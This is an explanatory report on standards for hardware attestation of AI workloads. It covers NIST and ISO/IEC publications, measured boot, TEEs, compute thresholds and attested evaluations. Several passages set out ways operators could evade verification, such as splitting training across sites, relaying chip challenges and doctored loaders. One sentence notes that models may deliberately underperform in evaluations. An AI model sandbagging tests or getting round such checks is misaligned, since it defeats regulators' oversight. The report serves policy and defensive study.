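# Standards for attesting that computing hardware runs approved AI workloads: what NIST and ISO have and what is missing

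## What compute attestation is, and what NIST and ISO publish

Compute attestation is a signed statement that computer hardware produces about what a machine has loaded or run. Anyone with the right public key can check the signature remotely and learn which firmware started the machine or which program is in its memory, without relying on the owner's word. The technique predates the current interest in AI. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set out a common vocabulary for the field in 2023 in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. Its examples include a company network that admits only laptops in a known good state and a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model only to devices that will keep it secret.

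More recently, people who work on AI policy have proposed using attestation on AI accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors) that train and run large models. A regulator could then check from signed records whether those chips run only the computations that a law or licence permits. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, writes that current rules and voluntary commitments rely heavily on what AI companies report about themselves. The same report surveys other checks, including network taps, power sensors, chip tracking and staff interviews, and finds that none gives complete assurance alone. A practical advantage of attestation is that advanced AI chips already contain much of the machinery it needs. However, researchers have repeatedly broken hardware security features, and nobody can patch a flaw in the silicon after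 manufacture.

A regulator and a chip maker can use the same signed record only if they agree on what it contains, how well the chip must protect its keys and who tests that protection. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, publishes standards that set out such agreements. Internationally, the main standards body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which works on computing with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

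### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file changes the output unpredictably. The best known general method of finding two different files with the same SHA-256 hash takes about 2^128 attempts, which no computer can make. So if the hash of a file equals a value recorded earlier, the file is for all practical purposes the same, and 32 bytes are enough to identify a model of several hundred gigabytes. In attestation, a hash that the machine records when it loads something is called a "measurement". A hash carries no information about what a model can do, and changing one of the model's weights in the last decimal place produces an unrelated hash.

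Digital signatures use a pair of keys: a private key sk that the signer keeps secret and a public key pk that anyone may have. The signer computes s = Sign(sk, m) for a message m, and anyone can run Verify(pk, m, s), which succeeds only if s came from sk and m has not changed since. A valid signature shows who signed and what they signed, but not whether the message is true.

The checker also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a public key to a person, company or device. A chip maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the key inside each chip. The checker stores only the root public key, called the "trust anchor", and follows the chain of certificates up to it. Birkholz and colleagues add that the checker must validate the whole path and look for revoked certificates. One stored key can therefore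 cover 10,000 chips, but it also covers every other chip from the same maker. The IETF document's example is an enterprise that wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop of a given brand. To do that, it needs something specific to each device, such as a list of device keys.

### Secure boot, measured boot and trusted execution environments

When a computer starts, code in read-only memory starts a bootloader, which starts the operating system's kernel, which starts applications. Each stage could tamper with the next, so security depends on a first component that everyone assumes is trustworthy, called the root of trust. According to Ruiloba Portilla, a root of trust in hardware is harder to tamper with than one in firmware, but also harder to repair or update. Either way, designers should keep it small.

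Secure boot uses the root of trust to refuse software. The manufacturer stores a public key in the device's read-only memory and signs its firmware with the matching private key. At start-up the device checks the signature and will not load code that fails. Measured boot refuses nothing. Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control and stores the result where later software cannot rewrite it, often in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. The TPM's register does not take overwriting. It accepts a new measurement m only by the rule

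new value = H(old value ‖ m),

where ‖ means joining the two strings end to end. Malicious software that loads third can add its own entries, but it cannot remove the measurement the second stage took of it, because that would mean running the hash backwards. Only a restart clears the register, and a restart begins the sequence again from the root.

Secure boot and remote attestation also differ in what the device must protect. Secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, so the device holds no secret. Remote attestation needs a private key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts that key can forge attestations. This difference matters to a regulator because a machine with only secure boot may be running the right software and still have no way to prove it to outsiders.

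A trusted execution environment (TEE) narrows the set of software that has to be trustworthy. It is an area of a processor that isolates the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts data before writing them to memory and decrypts them only for computation, which protects them even if the operating system is compromised. Commercial versions include Intel's Trust Domain Extensions and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization. "Confidential computing" is the trade name for processing data inside a TEE that can attest to its own state. (RAND also uses "attestation" for documents about an AI model's fairness or approved use. Those are statements by people, and a different thing from a chip's signature over a hash.)

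### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a particular server has loaded the model file that the model's developer registered. In the terminology of Birkholz and colleagues, the server is the attester, and the regulator, who acts on the answer, is the relying party. A verifier, a service that can assess this kind of hardware, sits between them. Two other parties contribute in advance. The chip maker is the endorser, which certifies the key inside the chip, and the model's developer is the reference value provider, which supplies the expected hash, h*. Someone, perhaps the regulator again, also writes the verifier's appraisal policy, the rules by which it accepts or rejects what it receives.

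1. The regulator asks the verifier for a challenge. The verifier generates a long random number n, a "nonce", notes the time, and passes n to the server through the regulator.
2. The server's loading software has by now read the model file and recorded its hash, h. The machine also holds the hashes of its firmware and operating system from start-up.
3. A protected component of the server assembles these hashes together with n and signs the whole with the chip's private key. The signed package is the evidence.
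4. The regulator receives the evidence and forwards it, unread, to the verifier.
5. The verifier follows the certificates up to the chip maker's root key and checks the signature. It confirms that n is the number it sent, and that the reply came soon enough. It compares the firmware and operating system hashes with known good values, and finally checks that h = h*.
6. The verifier signs its conclusion, the attestation result. The regulator applies its own rules to that result, for instance whether the developer's licence is still in force, and decides.

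The last comparison is meaningful only if the comparison of firmware and operating system in step 5 succeeds. Software computed h, and a doctored loader could report h* while loading something else. The verifier trusts h only because it has separate grounds to believe that the loader is the expected one. The layer below measured the loader, a lower layer measured that one, and so on down to the root of trust. The verifier has no evidence about the root of trust and relies on the maker's word.

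The random number prevents replay. Without it, the operator could save one genuine package of evidence and resend it every morning while the server did other work. Because the number changes each day, evidence signed with yesterday's number fails today's check.

A nonce does less than it may seem to, however. It shows that the signing happened after the challenge, whereas the measurement may be much older. If the server loaded the file three hours before the challenge, the evidence will contain a three-hour-old hash under a two-second-old signature. Birkholz and colleagues offer a correction for cases where the verifier has reason to trust the attester's own clock differences:

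(time of appraisal − time the nonce was sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold.

With the numbers above, the left side is about three hours and two seconds, and the verifier's policy determines whether that is acceptable. Even if it is, the server's state may change a moment after it signs. A verifier can also establish freshness with a signed timestamp or an "epoch ID". A signed timestamp needs a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack internally. An epoch ID is a marker that a distributor sends to everyone at intervals. It spares the verifier from tracking a separate nonce for every machine, but an attacker on the network can delay it.

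In the exchange above, the regulator consults the verifier each time, which the IETF document compares to an employer's background check. In the document's alternative "passport" model, the server first gets a signed result from the verifier, then shows it to any number of relying parties. Under this model, only the verifier needs to read a chip maker's particular evidence format, but every relying party has to read the result. The document therefore considers common formats more pressing for results than for evidence.

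The document supplies the names and the order of events. It is informational, outside the IETF's standards track, and defines no message format or protocol. The verifier's method of validating the attester's signatures is "critical to the secure operation" of the system, according to the document, but the architecture does not standardise it. Requirements that a regulator could enforce must come from elsewhere.

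### What NIST publishes

The catalogue on NIST's *Publications* page sorts the agency's security documents into several series, and the series determines how much weight a document has.

Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) carry the most authority of NIST's publications. One of them, FIPS 180-4, specifies SHA-256. Under NIST's *Procedures for Developing FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standards) Publications*, the agency writes a FIPS when a statute requires it or when the government has a compelling need that no acceptable voluntary standard meets. NIST announces each step in the Federal Register, usually with 30 to 90 days for comment, and the Secretary of Commerce approves the final text. NIST reviews every FIPS at least once every five years. According to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, the applicability section of each FIPS states when it is mandatory, and none applies to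 national security systems. Agencies have been unable to waive a mandatory FIPS since a 2002 law ended the waiver process.

Special Publications contain guidelines, recommendations and technical specifications. The SP 800 series, which began in 1990, covers computer security, and SP 1800 contains practice guides. Many SP 800 documents use the word "shall" often, which newcomers mistake for a requirement to adopt the document. NIST explains that "shall" marks what a correct implementation requires, while the duty to implement the document comes from a statute, regulation or policy. Companies outside government adopt the series voluntarily unless a contract obliges them. NIST also notes that other bodies with oversight responsibilities may require the people they oversee to follow a publication, which is how an AI regulator would make one mandatory.

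NIST's Interagency or Internal Reports (IRs), which present research findings, and its Cybersecurity White Papers rank below these. An IR can describe a working system in detail without setting any requirements.

Any of these may exist only as a draft. NIST adds "ipd" to the number of an initial public draft and "2pd" to a second. On 29 May 2026 it published IR 8320E ipd, a report in *Hardware-Enabled Security* that bears on attestation and covers confidential computing for AI workloads in the cloud (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026). Comments were open until 13 July. NIST has also published an initial public draft of SP 800-239, on the security of AI data centres. A regulator who cites a draft is citing a proposal that can change in substance before it becomes final.

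NIST's unit for advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department formed in June 2025 from the US AI Safety Institute. It tests AI models and works with companies on voluntary standards. Like the rest of NIST, it has no regulatory powers.

### What ISO and IEC publish

ISO and IEC write their computing standards through a joint committee, JTC 1, in which each country has one vote. Their main product is the International Standard. A Technical Specification can also contain requirements, but it covers subjects where the technology is still developing or full agreement is not yet possible. According to ISO, a Technical Report provides information and sets no requirements, while a Publicly Available Specification is a quicker product for urgent needs that ISO must convert or withdraw within six years.

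ISO describes six stages in developing an International Standard and gives them numeric codes, which appear on each project's web page.

| Stage | Label | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | NWIP (new work item proposal) | Three-month vote. A simple majority of participating members must approve, and at least five must nominate experts |
| Preparatory | WD (working draft) | A working group of experts writes the text |
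| Committee | CD (committee draft) | National members comment and vote until they reach consensus |
| Enquiry | DIS (draft International Standard), code 40.20 during the ballot | Twelve-week vote of all ISO member bodies |
| Approval | FDIS (final draft), code 50.20 during the ballot | Eight-week yes-or-no vote |
| Publication | IS, code 60.60 | ISO publishes the standard |

To pass either of the later ballots, a draft needs two thirds of the committee's participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. A committee draft (CD) is still a long way from becoming a standard, while a final draft international standard (FDIS) only has to pass a yes-or-no vote.

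Two subcommittees of JTC 1 matter for attestation. SC 27 handles information security and privacy, and SC 42 handles artificial intelligence. In August 2026, SC 27 had 257 publications, 69 standards in development and 55 participating countries (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). If all 55 voted, a draft would need 37 in favour. SC 27 has five working groups, including one for cryptography and one for security evaluation. Its best-known standards are ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, and ISO/IEC 15408, the criteria laboratories use to evaluate secure products. SC 42 was created in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. ISO's page for the committee lists a liaison that gives SC 42 and SC 27 access to each other's documents. A standard for attesting AI workloads would draw on both fields, because it would have to cover signed evidence, which is SC 27's subject,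 and define what counts as an AI model or a training run, which is SC 42's.

None of these publications binds a company by itself. In guidance for its drafters, ISO (2019) says its standards are voluntary and that legislation takes precedence over them. Most NIST documents are also voluntary outside the federal government, unless a law, licence or contract requires their use.

### The example claim

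The server in the walk-through showed that it had loaded one file, at roughly one moment. A regulator would more likely face something of this kind from the operator of a data centre:

"All 10,000 accelerators at this site ran only workloads on the approved list in March."

March has 744 hours, so the claim covers 7.44 million accelerator-hours, including those for which nobody requested attestation. Most uses of attestation that Birkholz and colleagues describe inform decisions about what to allow next, such as whether to admit a laptop to a network or release a key. Here the regulator is judging a month that has already passed. The claim follows only if all six of these premises hold.

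1. "Approved" is defined. Somebody has drawn up the list, and there is a rule for deciding whether a given computation is on it.
2. The devices are genuine. Each signing key belongs to a real chip from a known maker, running known firmware, and the chips are the ones at this site.
3. The evidence describes what ran. It covers the model, the code and the job across all the servers involved, as well as the firmware that started them.
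4. The owner cannot forge the evidence, although the hardware sits in the owner's building and the owner is the party under suspicion.
5. Nothing else ran. The records account for all of the accelerators' time in March, and not merely for the jobs the operator chose to show.
6. The law accepts the verdict. The regulator has the authority to demand the evidence and to act on what the verifier concludes from it.

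## What "approved workload" would have to mean

The first premise of the example claim is that "approved" has a definition. A regulator could write entries of at least four kinds on its list:

- a particular program, such as one version of an inference server (the software that answers users' requests with a trained model);
- a particular model, whichever program runs it;
- a class of computation, such as all inference, plus any training run below 10^25 operations;
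- a purpose or a user, such as drug discovery by companies that hold a licence.

Comparing hashes, as the verifier did in the walk-through, is enough to check approval by program or by model. It is not enough to check approval by class of computation or by purpose, because a hash does not show whether a program trains models or serves them, how many operations it will perform, or who will read the output. Someone has to examine the program or model beforehand and vouch for these properties.

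Computer scientists call the resulting scheme property attestation. In the usual arrangement, described in *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a trusted authority gives the verifier the measurements for which a property holds. If the machine's signed measurement is among them, the verifier concludes that the machine has the property. The chip supplies only a signed hash, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the authority's examination. For this reason *Laminator* (2024), which Chantasantitam and colleagues extend, assumes two roots of trust: the maker of the TEE and the certifiers who vouch for properties. A computer can test some properties, such as a model's accuracy, but for others, such as where a dataset came from, the verifier must rely on the certifier's signed statement.

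The chip maker can act as the authority for firmware because it wrote the few versions in circulation, but AI workloads have no equivalent authority. Ruiloba Portilla describes three ways to examine a program before its hash goes on a list. An outside auditor can read the source code and sign the hash, which is slow. Several reviewers inside the company can sign it together, which relies on the company's honesty. Or reviewing software, perhaps an AI agent, can read the code inside a TEE and attest its verdict without exposing the code. Ruiloba Portilla found no procedure for any of these methods in 84 standards, but the survey was a student project that used AI tools to help choose and rate the standards, and it may have missed some.

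Even if attestation shows that a workload has a required property, it cannot help determine whether requiring that property achieves the policy's aim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, distinguishes confirming that a declared model produced certain outputs from confirming that the model has the required properties. It adds that a regulator may verify that a model took fewer than X operations to train and still need a separate analysis to learn whether a limit of X addresses the original worry.

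### Cases that break a simple list

The hash in a list entry for a Python environment, the usual setup for machine-learning research, covers the Python interpreter and the libraries but not the scripts the interpreter will read, which count as data. The verifier therefore receives the same hash whether a researcher is analysing X-rays or training a large language model. Configuration files cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because a few lines of text can determine whether an approved training program produces a model with a hundred million parameters or a trillion.

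Measuring every script and configuration file and refusing any that is not on an approved list would probably work for a production server whose code changes once a month. In a research cluster, people edit scripts all day, so the regulator would have to approve thousands of files that nobody has time to read, or else keep interactive research off the attested machines. Some programs, such as AI agents that write and execute scripts, also run code that did not exist when they started. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to verify a workload's code, and the location of its model and data, when the operator may be trying to hide them.

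An operator could run approved training code on prohibited data. Chantasantitam and colleagues address this by measuring more than the code. Their evidence for a training run contains hashes of the configuration, the model's architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into units called tokens), the dataset and the finished model, all under one signature. The dataset is difficult to hash reliably because a training corpus can exceed 800 gigabytes, too much for protected memory, and the program reads it in random order from a disk that the operator controls. If the machine hashed the files first and read them later, the operator could swap them in between.

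Their system therefore hashes each record at the moment of use and multiplies the results together:

MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n),

where dᵢ is record i and the multiplication takes place in a large finite field, so that the result keeps a fixed size. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so random reading does no harm. The record's number goes into each hash so that the operator cannot hand over record 7 when the program requests record 3. Two full passes through the data square the product, which means that the verifier also needs to know how many passes the run made. If the authority has published an ordinary hash of the dataset, a separate attested step computes both values from the same data and signs them as a pair.

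The paper's headline figure is an overhead below 11% for common operations, but the overhead is much higher for light work on large datasets. Computing word statistics over the full BookCorpus collection of novels took 332 minutes without the measurements and 577 with them when the data stayed on disk. When the data fitted into protected memory, the difference was a few seconds. The team trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch, so the training figures come from a run thousands of times smaller than those a regulator would worry about.

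This identifies the data but does not show whether they are prohibited. A regulator could check that in two ways. It could register the hashes of permitted datasets, so that the verifier would detect even one added record. Or it could accept unregistered data if a screening program, running inside the TEE, finds nothing forbidden and signs that finding together with the dataset's hash. The word-statistics operation already works this way. Screening admits new data without a fresh approval each time, but it depends on the program's accuracy, and such a program would tend to miss small amounts of harmful material. Ruiloba Portilla reports the same weakness in current methods of proving what data trained a model.

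Frequent updates make it hard to approve models one by one. A company that fine-tunes its model every week (trains it a little further on new data) produces 52 new hashes a year. Even harmless changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision or dividing them among a different number of files, produce a new hash. The regulator could test and list every version, or it could approve a starting model and a recipe for changing it, and accept any model the recipe produces. A prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues provides evidence that could support the second option. It attests a fine-tuning run by signing the hashes of the old model, the new model, the settings, the type of modification and any dataset used. A verifier can chain these records from the registered model to the one now answering users. The chain proves that one model was derived from the other, but not that the new model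 still refuses the requests the registered one refused, so approving a recipe assumes that it is safe on every permitted dataset. Ruiloba Portilla also notes that it is unclear what a registry of models should store about updates after release, or how anyone would check it.

Forbidden use of an approved model is a harder problem still, because the weights, the server and the configuration may all be what the regulator approved. The same model can help one user debug a hospital's scheduling software and another write malware. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash the prompts and answers, for single exchanges and for whole chat sessions, so that someone can later check that a given answer came from a given model. But the hash of a prompt doesn't show what the user meant to do with the reply.

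A regulator can turn part of the purpose into a program. It could approve the model only in combination with a specific request filter, specific standing instructions and a component that admits only customers with a valid credential, and put the hash of the whole combination on the list. The verifier would then know that the filter ran, but not that it caught everything, since a patient user can divide a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions. The credential is only a statement by its issuer, like Laminator's certificate for the origin of a dataset. Ruiloba Portilla lists checking safety measures after deployment among the problems that have no working method.

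### Counting operations

Regulators have mostly defined classes of computation by numerical thresholds. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part). The presumption brings extra duties, but the Act does not forbid crossing the threshold, nor does it license data centres. The threshold is still a convenient test of what an inference-only licence would have to prevent.

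Assume that each of the site's 10,000 accelerators achieves 5×10^14 operations a second in practice. Then

10,000 × 5×10^14 = 5×10^18 operations a second, and

10^25 ÷ (5×10^18) = 2×10^6 seconds, or about 23 days.

The assumption is reasonable. An example in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) takes the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 989 trillion operations a second and its utilisation as 50%, which gives 4.9×10^14 operations a second. Over all of March, the site could perform 1.34×10^25 operations. A site with permission only to serve models could therefore train a model past the EU's threshold with a week left in the month.

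But little can be concluded from the site's total. A month of answering users' questions can involve as many operations as a month of training on the same chips. Power readings can help to tell the two apart, but Ruiloba Portilla judges such classification too coarse for most specific rules, since it cannot separate one kind of training from another. The legal threshold also applies to a model, not to a site. A developer who spread the run over ten sites of this size would need 2.3 days at each, ignoring communication overhead, and no site's records would show more than a tenth of the run.

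Even with complete records, the count depends on rules that somebody has to write down. The Commission's annex is the most detailed public attempt. It offers two formulas. One multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed and the average utilisation. The other applies to large language models of the common "dense transformer" type and takes

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter for the forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, and about four for the backward pass, which works out how to correct it. On this formula a model with 400 billion parameters reaches 10^25 after some 4.2 trillion tokens.

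The definition must first specify how to count operations at different numerical precisions. The European Commission (2025) counts all operations equally, regardless of precision. An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so under this rule a site that trained in 8 bits would cross the threshold in about 12 days instead of 23. A rule that weighted each operation by its number of bits would count 8-bit and 16-bit training at about the same rate.

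The general principle is to count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex excludes exploratory research that yields only lessons for the staff, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data (training text that a model has written) if the developer discards the results. It does not mention the more common case of a training run that goes wrong and restarts from a saved copy of the weights. Under the general principle, the abandoned computing presumably does not count. But nobody can tell at the time whether a stretch of training will be abandoned, so a record signed during the run would need reclassifying if that happened.

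Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent", also lowers the figure, because the parent's training compute does not count towards the smaller model's total. A developer could use 3×10^25 operations to train the parent and 10^24 to train the smaller model, and only the parent would exceed the threshold.

Synthetic data are the clearest example of why a counter on a chip could not apply these rules unaided. The annex counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that are not publicly accessible, including discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. Suppose that the generating model and the model in training are the same size and that training reads each kept sample once. Generating a sample takes only a forward pass, or 2 units of compute, while training on one takes 6. The 100 samples then take 200 units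 and training on the ten takes 60, for a total of 260. If the data are publicly accessible, the annex does not require the developer to include the 200, and the count falls to 60 for an identical sequence of operations. Generating the data is also inference, since a finished model is producing text. An inference-only site could therefore add to the training compute of a model at another site without updating a single parameter, and every hash in its evidence would belong to an approved inference server.

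Other exclusions also make a hardware count differ from the legal one. Evaluations do not count, nor does the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training. The annex also excludes intermediate calculations that are repeated to save memory, which a measure of chip activity would include. It allows an overall error of 30% of the reported estimate. A report of 7.7×10^24 is therefore compatible with a true figure of 10^25, a difference of more than five days of work by every chip at the example site.

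The Commission applies a compute test to modified models too. According to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a briefing from the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that modifies another's model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the company cannot know that figure and the original is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or 3.3×10^24. A regulator could use this test to decide when a fine-tuned model needs fresh approval, but the regulator would have to specify whether "the modification" means one weekly update or all of them together. If the example site did nothing except fine-tune one model, it would use 3.0×10^24 operations in a week, just under the threshold, and 1.2×10^25 in four weeks.

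The threshold may also change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it reflected 2023 technology, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments had urged. An entry for "training below 10^25" therefore needs a date and a named counting rule before two verifiers could be sure of reaching the same answer.

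### Binding approval to an evaluation

Approval could depend on what a model does in tests instead of on how much computing went into it. The difficulty would be showing that the tested model is the one in use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the tests inside a TEE and signing the result together with the model's hash. Its three-step design assumes that the developer will not share the weights and that the auditor will not share the test questions, since the developer could train the model on them.

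1. If the TEE is too small for the full model M, the developer sends M to it in encrypted form. The TEE compresses M into a smaller version, M_q, by storing each weight in fewer bits. It signs the two hashes as a pair and publishes the signature in a public log.
2. A fresh TEE starts from a published software image, creates an encryption key and attests to both. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation, then send the encrypted model and the encrypted test code and data. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the audit to the overall score R, and publishes it.
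3. When the model goes into service, another TEE fetches these statements and shuts down if the hash of the model it has received does not match. With each answer it signs a record that links the model, the prompt, the answer and R.

This would appeal to a regulator because the list could contain a condition, such as "any model that scores at least x on audit A", and the hashes of models that meet it could be taken from the log. A model updated weekly would then need a test each week, but the regulator would not need to make a new decision.

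The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves to run Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight. The team sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. XSum tests summaries of news articles, which the team scored by similarity to a reference summary. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. ToxicChat contains real user messages, some of them attempts to provoke toxic replies. The team repeated the tests on the same kind of processor without an enclave, once with the same number of cores and once at the same hourly price, and also on a GPU with the uncompressed model.

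| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| XSum similarity | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| ToxicChat, toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference and 2.2 times as much as ordinary CPU inference. By their own prices, however, it costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The 21.7 figure compares a plain four-core machine ($2.61) with the GPU ($0.12), and the enclave roughly doubles the cost of the plain machine. Their figure of 2 for the enclave's own overhead holds against either CPU machine, at 2.2 times with equal cores and 1.9 times at an equal hourly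 price. The prototype generates 1.84 tokens a second, so 100,000 tokens take 15 hours, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU.

Most of this comes from running on CPUs, because Nitro Enclaves do not support GPUs. The team expects a version on GPUs with confidential computing to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, though that estimate may be too high. Chantasantitam and colleagues attest evaluations such as MMLU, along with other operations, on an Nvidia H100, but their baseline already runs inside a TEE, so their overhead figure excludes the TEE's own overhead.

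The scores matter less than the overhead, since the experiment was meant to show that the method works. The gap between the enclave and the GPU on MMLU reflects compression and a different context size, and the toxicity rates of 2.4% and 2.6% differ by only one reply in 500. But the MMLU gap exposes a weakness in the compression step. The log proves that the compressed model, M_q, came from the original, M, and the developer may then deploy M based on M_q's score. If M_q is noticeably less able than M, a test for dangerous abilities could pass a model that should fail.

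The published protocols also omit replay protection and key rotation, which a real system would need. Everyone also has to trust the hardware vendor, here Amazon. Running the audit on several vendors' TEEs would prevent any single vendor from falsifying the result, but any one broken TEE could then leak the weights or the test questions. Signing the result also does not improve the test itself. Of the three benchmarks, only ToxicChat measures something a safety regulator would recognise as a hazard. Models can also underperform on purpose during evaluations, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge, and a TEE would still sign the misleading score.

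### Names and signatures for software, models and datasets

A hash on an approved list is useful only if people can find out what it stands for. People in software supply-chain security have worked on that problem for years, and five documents from the field are relevant here. NIST wrote two, ISO/IEC adopted one, and the other two come from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation.

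| Document | Edition | What it provides | What a workload list would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218, Secure Software Development Framework | Version 1.1, 2022; draft of version 1.2, December 2025 | Practices for developers, such as publishing a hash or signature for each release and keeping records of its components | A file format, and anything about running the software |
| NIST SP 800-218A | 2024 | Additional practices for AI models: protecting weights, checking the integrity of training and fine-tuning data | Deployment and operation, which lie outside its scope |
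| ISO/IEC 5962 | 2021 | A format (SPDX 2.2.1) for listing a package's components, suppliers, licences and file hashes | Fields for models, datasets and training runs |
| SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) | Version 1.0, 2023 | A signed record of how a build service produced a file, with graded levels of protection against forgery | A way to describe a job, as opposed to a file |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Version 1.0, 2025 | One signature over a list of the hashes of all of a model's files | The model's properties, or its relation to earlier versions |

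The two NIST documents are guidance on organising development, so a company could follow both in full and still publish nothing that a verifier's software could read. The ISO/IEC standard defines a machine-readable format, SPDX, and a regulator could require an SPDX file for each program on its list. The 2021 edition covers only software packages, but SPDX 3.0, which the Linux Foundation released in 2024, adds profiles for AI models and datasets. These have fields such as the type of model and information about its training. The developer fills in those fields, and a signature on the file proves only that the developer wrote them.

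SLSA most directly addresses the problem of knowing what a hash represents. Compiling the same source code twice often gives two different files, because details such as timestamps get into the output, so an auditor who has read the source cannot simply recompile it to get the hash of the program in use. A SLSA provenance record links the source to the program by listing the hash of the finished file, the identity of the build service, the source and the build parameters. Level 1 requires only that the record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and Level 3 also requires the service to keep its customers from tampering with the signing key. Ruiloba Portilla rated only one of seven supply-chain standards as highly relevant to hardware verification. That seems too harsh, because without a record like SLSA's, nothing connects an approved hash to the source that the auditor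 read.

Like a build, a training run takes in code, settings and data and produces weights, so a model could in principle have a SLSA record. That record would resemble the training evidence that Chantasantitam and colleagues produce. The important difference is that the build service signs a SLSA record, whereas the processor's own key signs the training evidence. If the build service belongs to the company under inspection, the regulator is back to relying on the company's word.

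OpenSSF Model Signing can identify a model that consists of dozens of large files. The signer hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so that a missing, added or altered file causes verification to fail. The same procedure works for datasets, which are also sets of files. A fine-tuned model gets a new manifest and a new signature, and the signature does not show that the model descends from an approved one.

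None of the five contains a workload manifest, meaning a signed file that describes a whole job. For the model with weekly updates, the manifest would have to hold the hashes of the server image and of each script and configuration file, the model's hash and lineage, the datasets used in fine-tuning, the kind of operation, the number of operations and the rule for counting them, a pointer to the attested test result, the customers allowed to use the model, and an expiry date. Pieces of this exist in different formats from different bodies. A verifier that received them would have to work out whether the SPDX file, the SLSA record and the model signature all referred to the same job.

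A verifier would also need agreed definitions of workload properties. Without them, one verifier could record the generation of synthetic data as inference and another could record it as training, and both would have some justification. ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard that SC 42 published in 2022, defines general AI terms for human readers. That is some help in drafting a regulation, but little help to a program that must sort jobs into permitted and forbidden classes. Even a single property can be hard to define. The Commission's annex defines training compute with several inclusions, six exclusions and a 30% margin, and the definition still relies on the provider's "best judgement", which no verifier can compute.

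## Proving that the device is genuine and its firmware known

A hash of a model is evidence only if the verifier has reason to believe that a real accelerator signed it and that the accelerator runs firmware the verifier recognises. At the example site, this involves 10,000 keys, each inside a chip from a known factory, and 10,000 sets of firmware measurements. Standards bodies have worked on this problem longer than on the rest of the claim because buyers of ordinary servers wanted the same assurance long before anyone proposed licensing AI workloads.

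### From a secret in the chip to a certificate

During production, the maker gives each chip a unique secret, usually by burning a random number into fuses, which are tiny links in the silicon that the factory can break but nobody can restore. Only the first code to run at start-up can read the fuses. The secret is the basis for a certificate.

1. The chip computes a key pair from the secret. The same secret always gives the same pair, and the private key stays inside the chip.
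2. A machine in the factory reads out the public key and sends it, with the chip's serial number, to the maker's certificate authority.
3. The authority signs a certificate for that public key, which joins it to the maker's chain of certificates.
4. The chip stores the whole chain in ordinary memory, since nothing in it is secret.
5. Years later, the chip signs a verifier's random number, and the verifier checks the signature against the chain.

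A counterfeiter can copy the certificate chain from a genuine chip but cannot answer the challenge. But the verifier cannot observe step 2. If someone in the factory submitted a public key whose matching private key was stored on a laptop, the authority would certify a chip that existed only as software. A regulator who accepts the certificate therefore trusts the maker's factory as well as its chips.

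The certificate also doesn't show where the chip is. An operator could pass the challenge to a genuine accelerator in another country and return its reply. Ruiloba Portilla lists chip location as an unsolved problem. Supporting the last part of the second premise, that these are the chips at this site, therefore also requires an inventory that links keys to a place.

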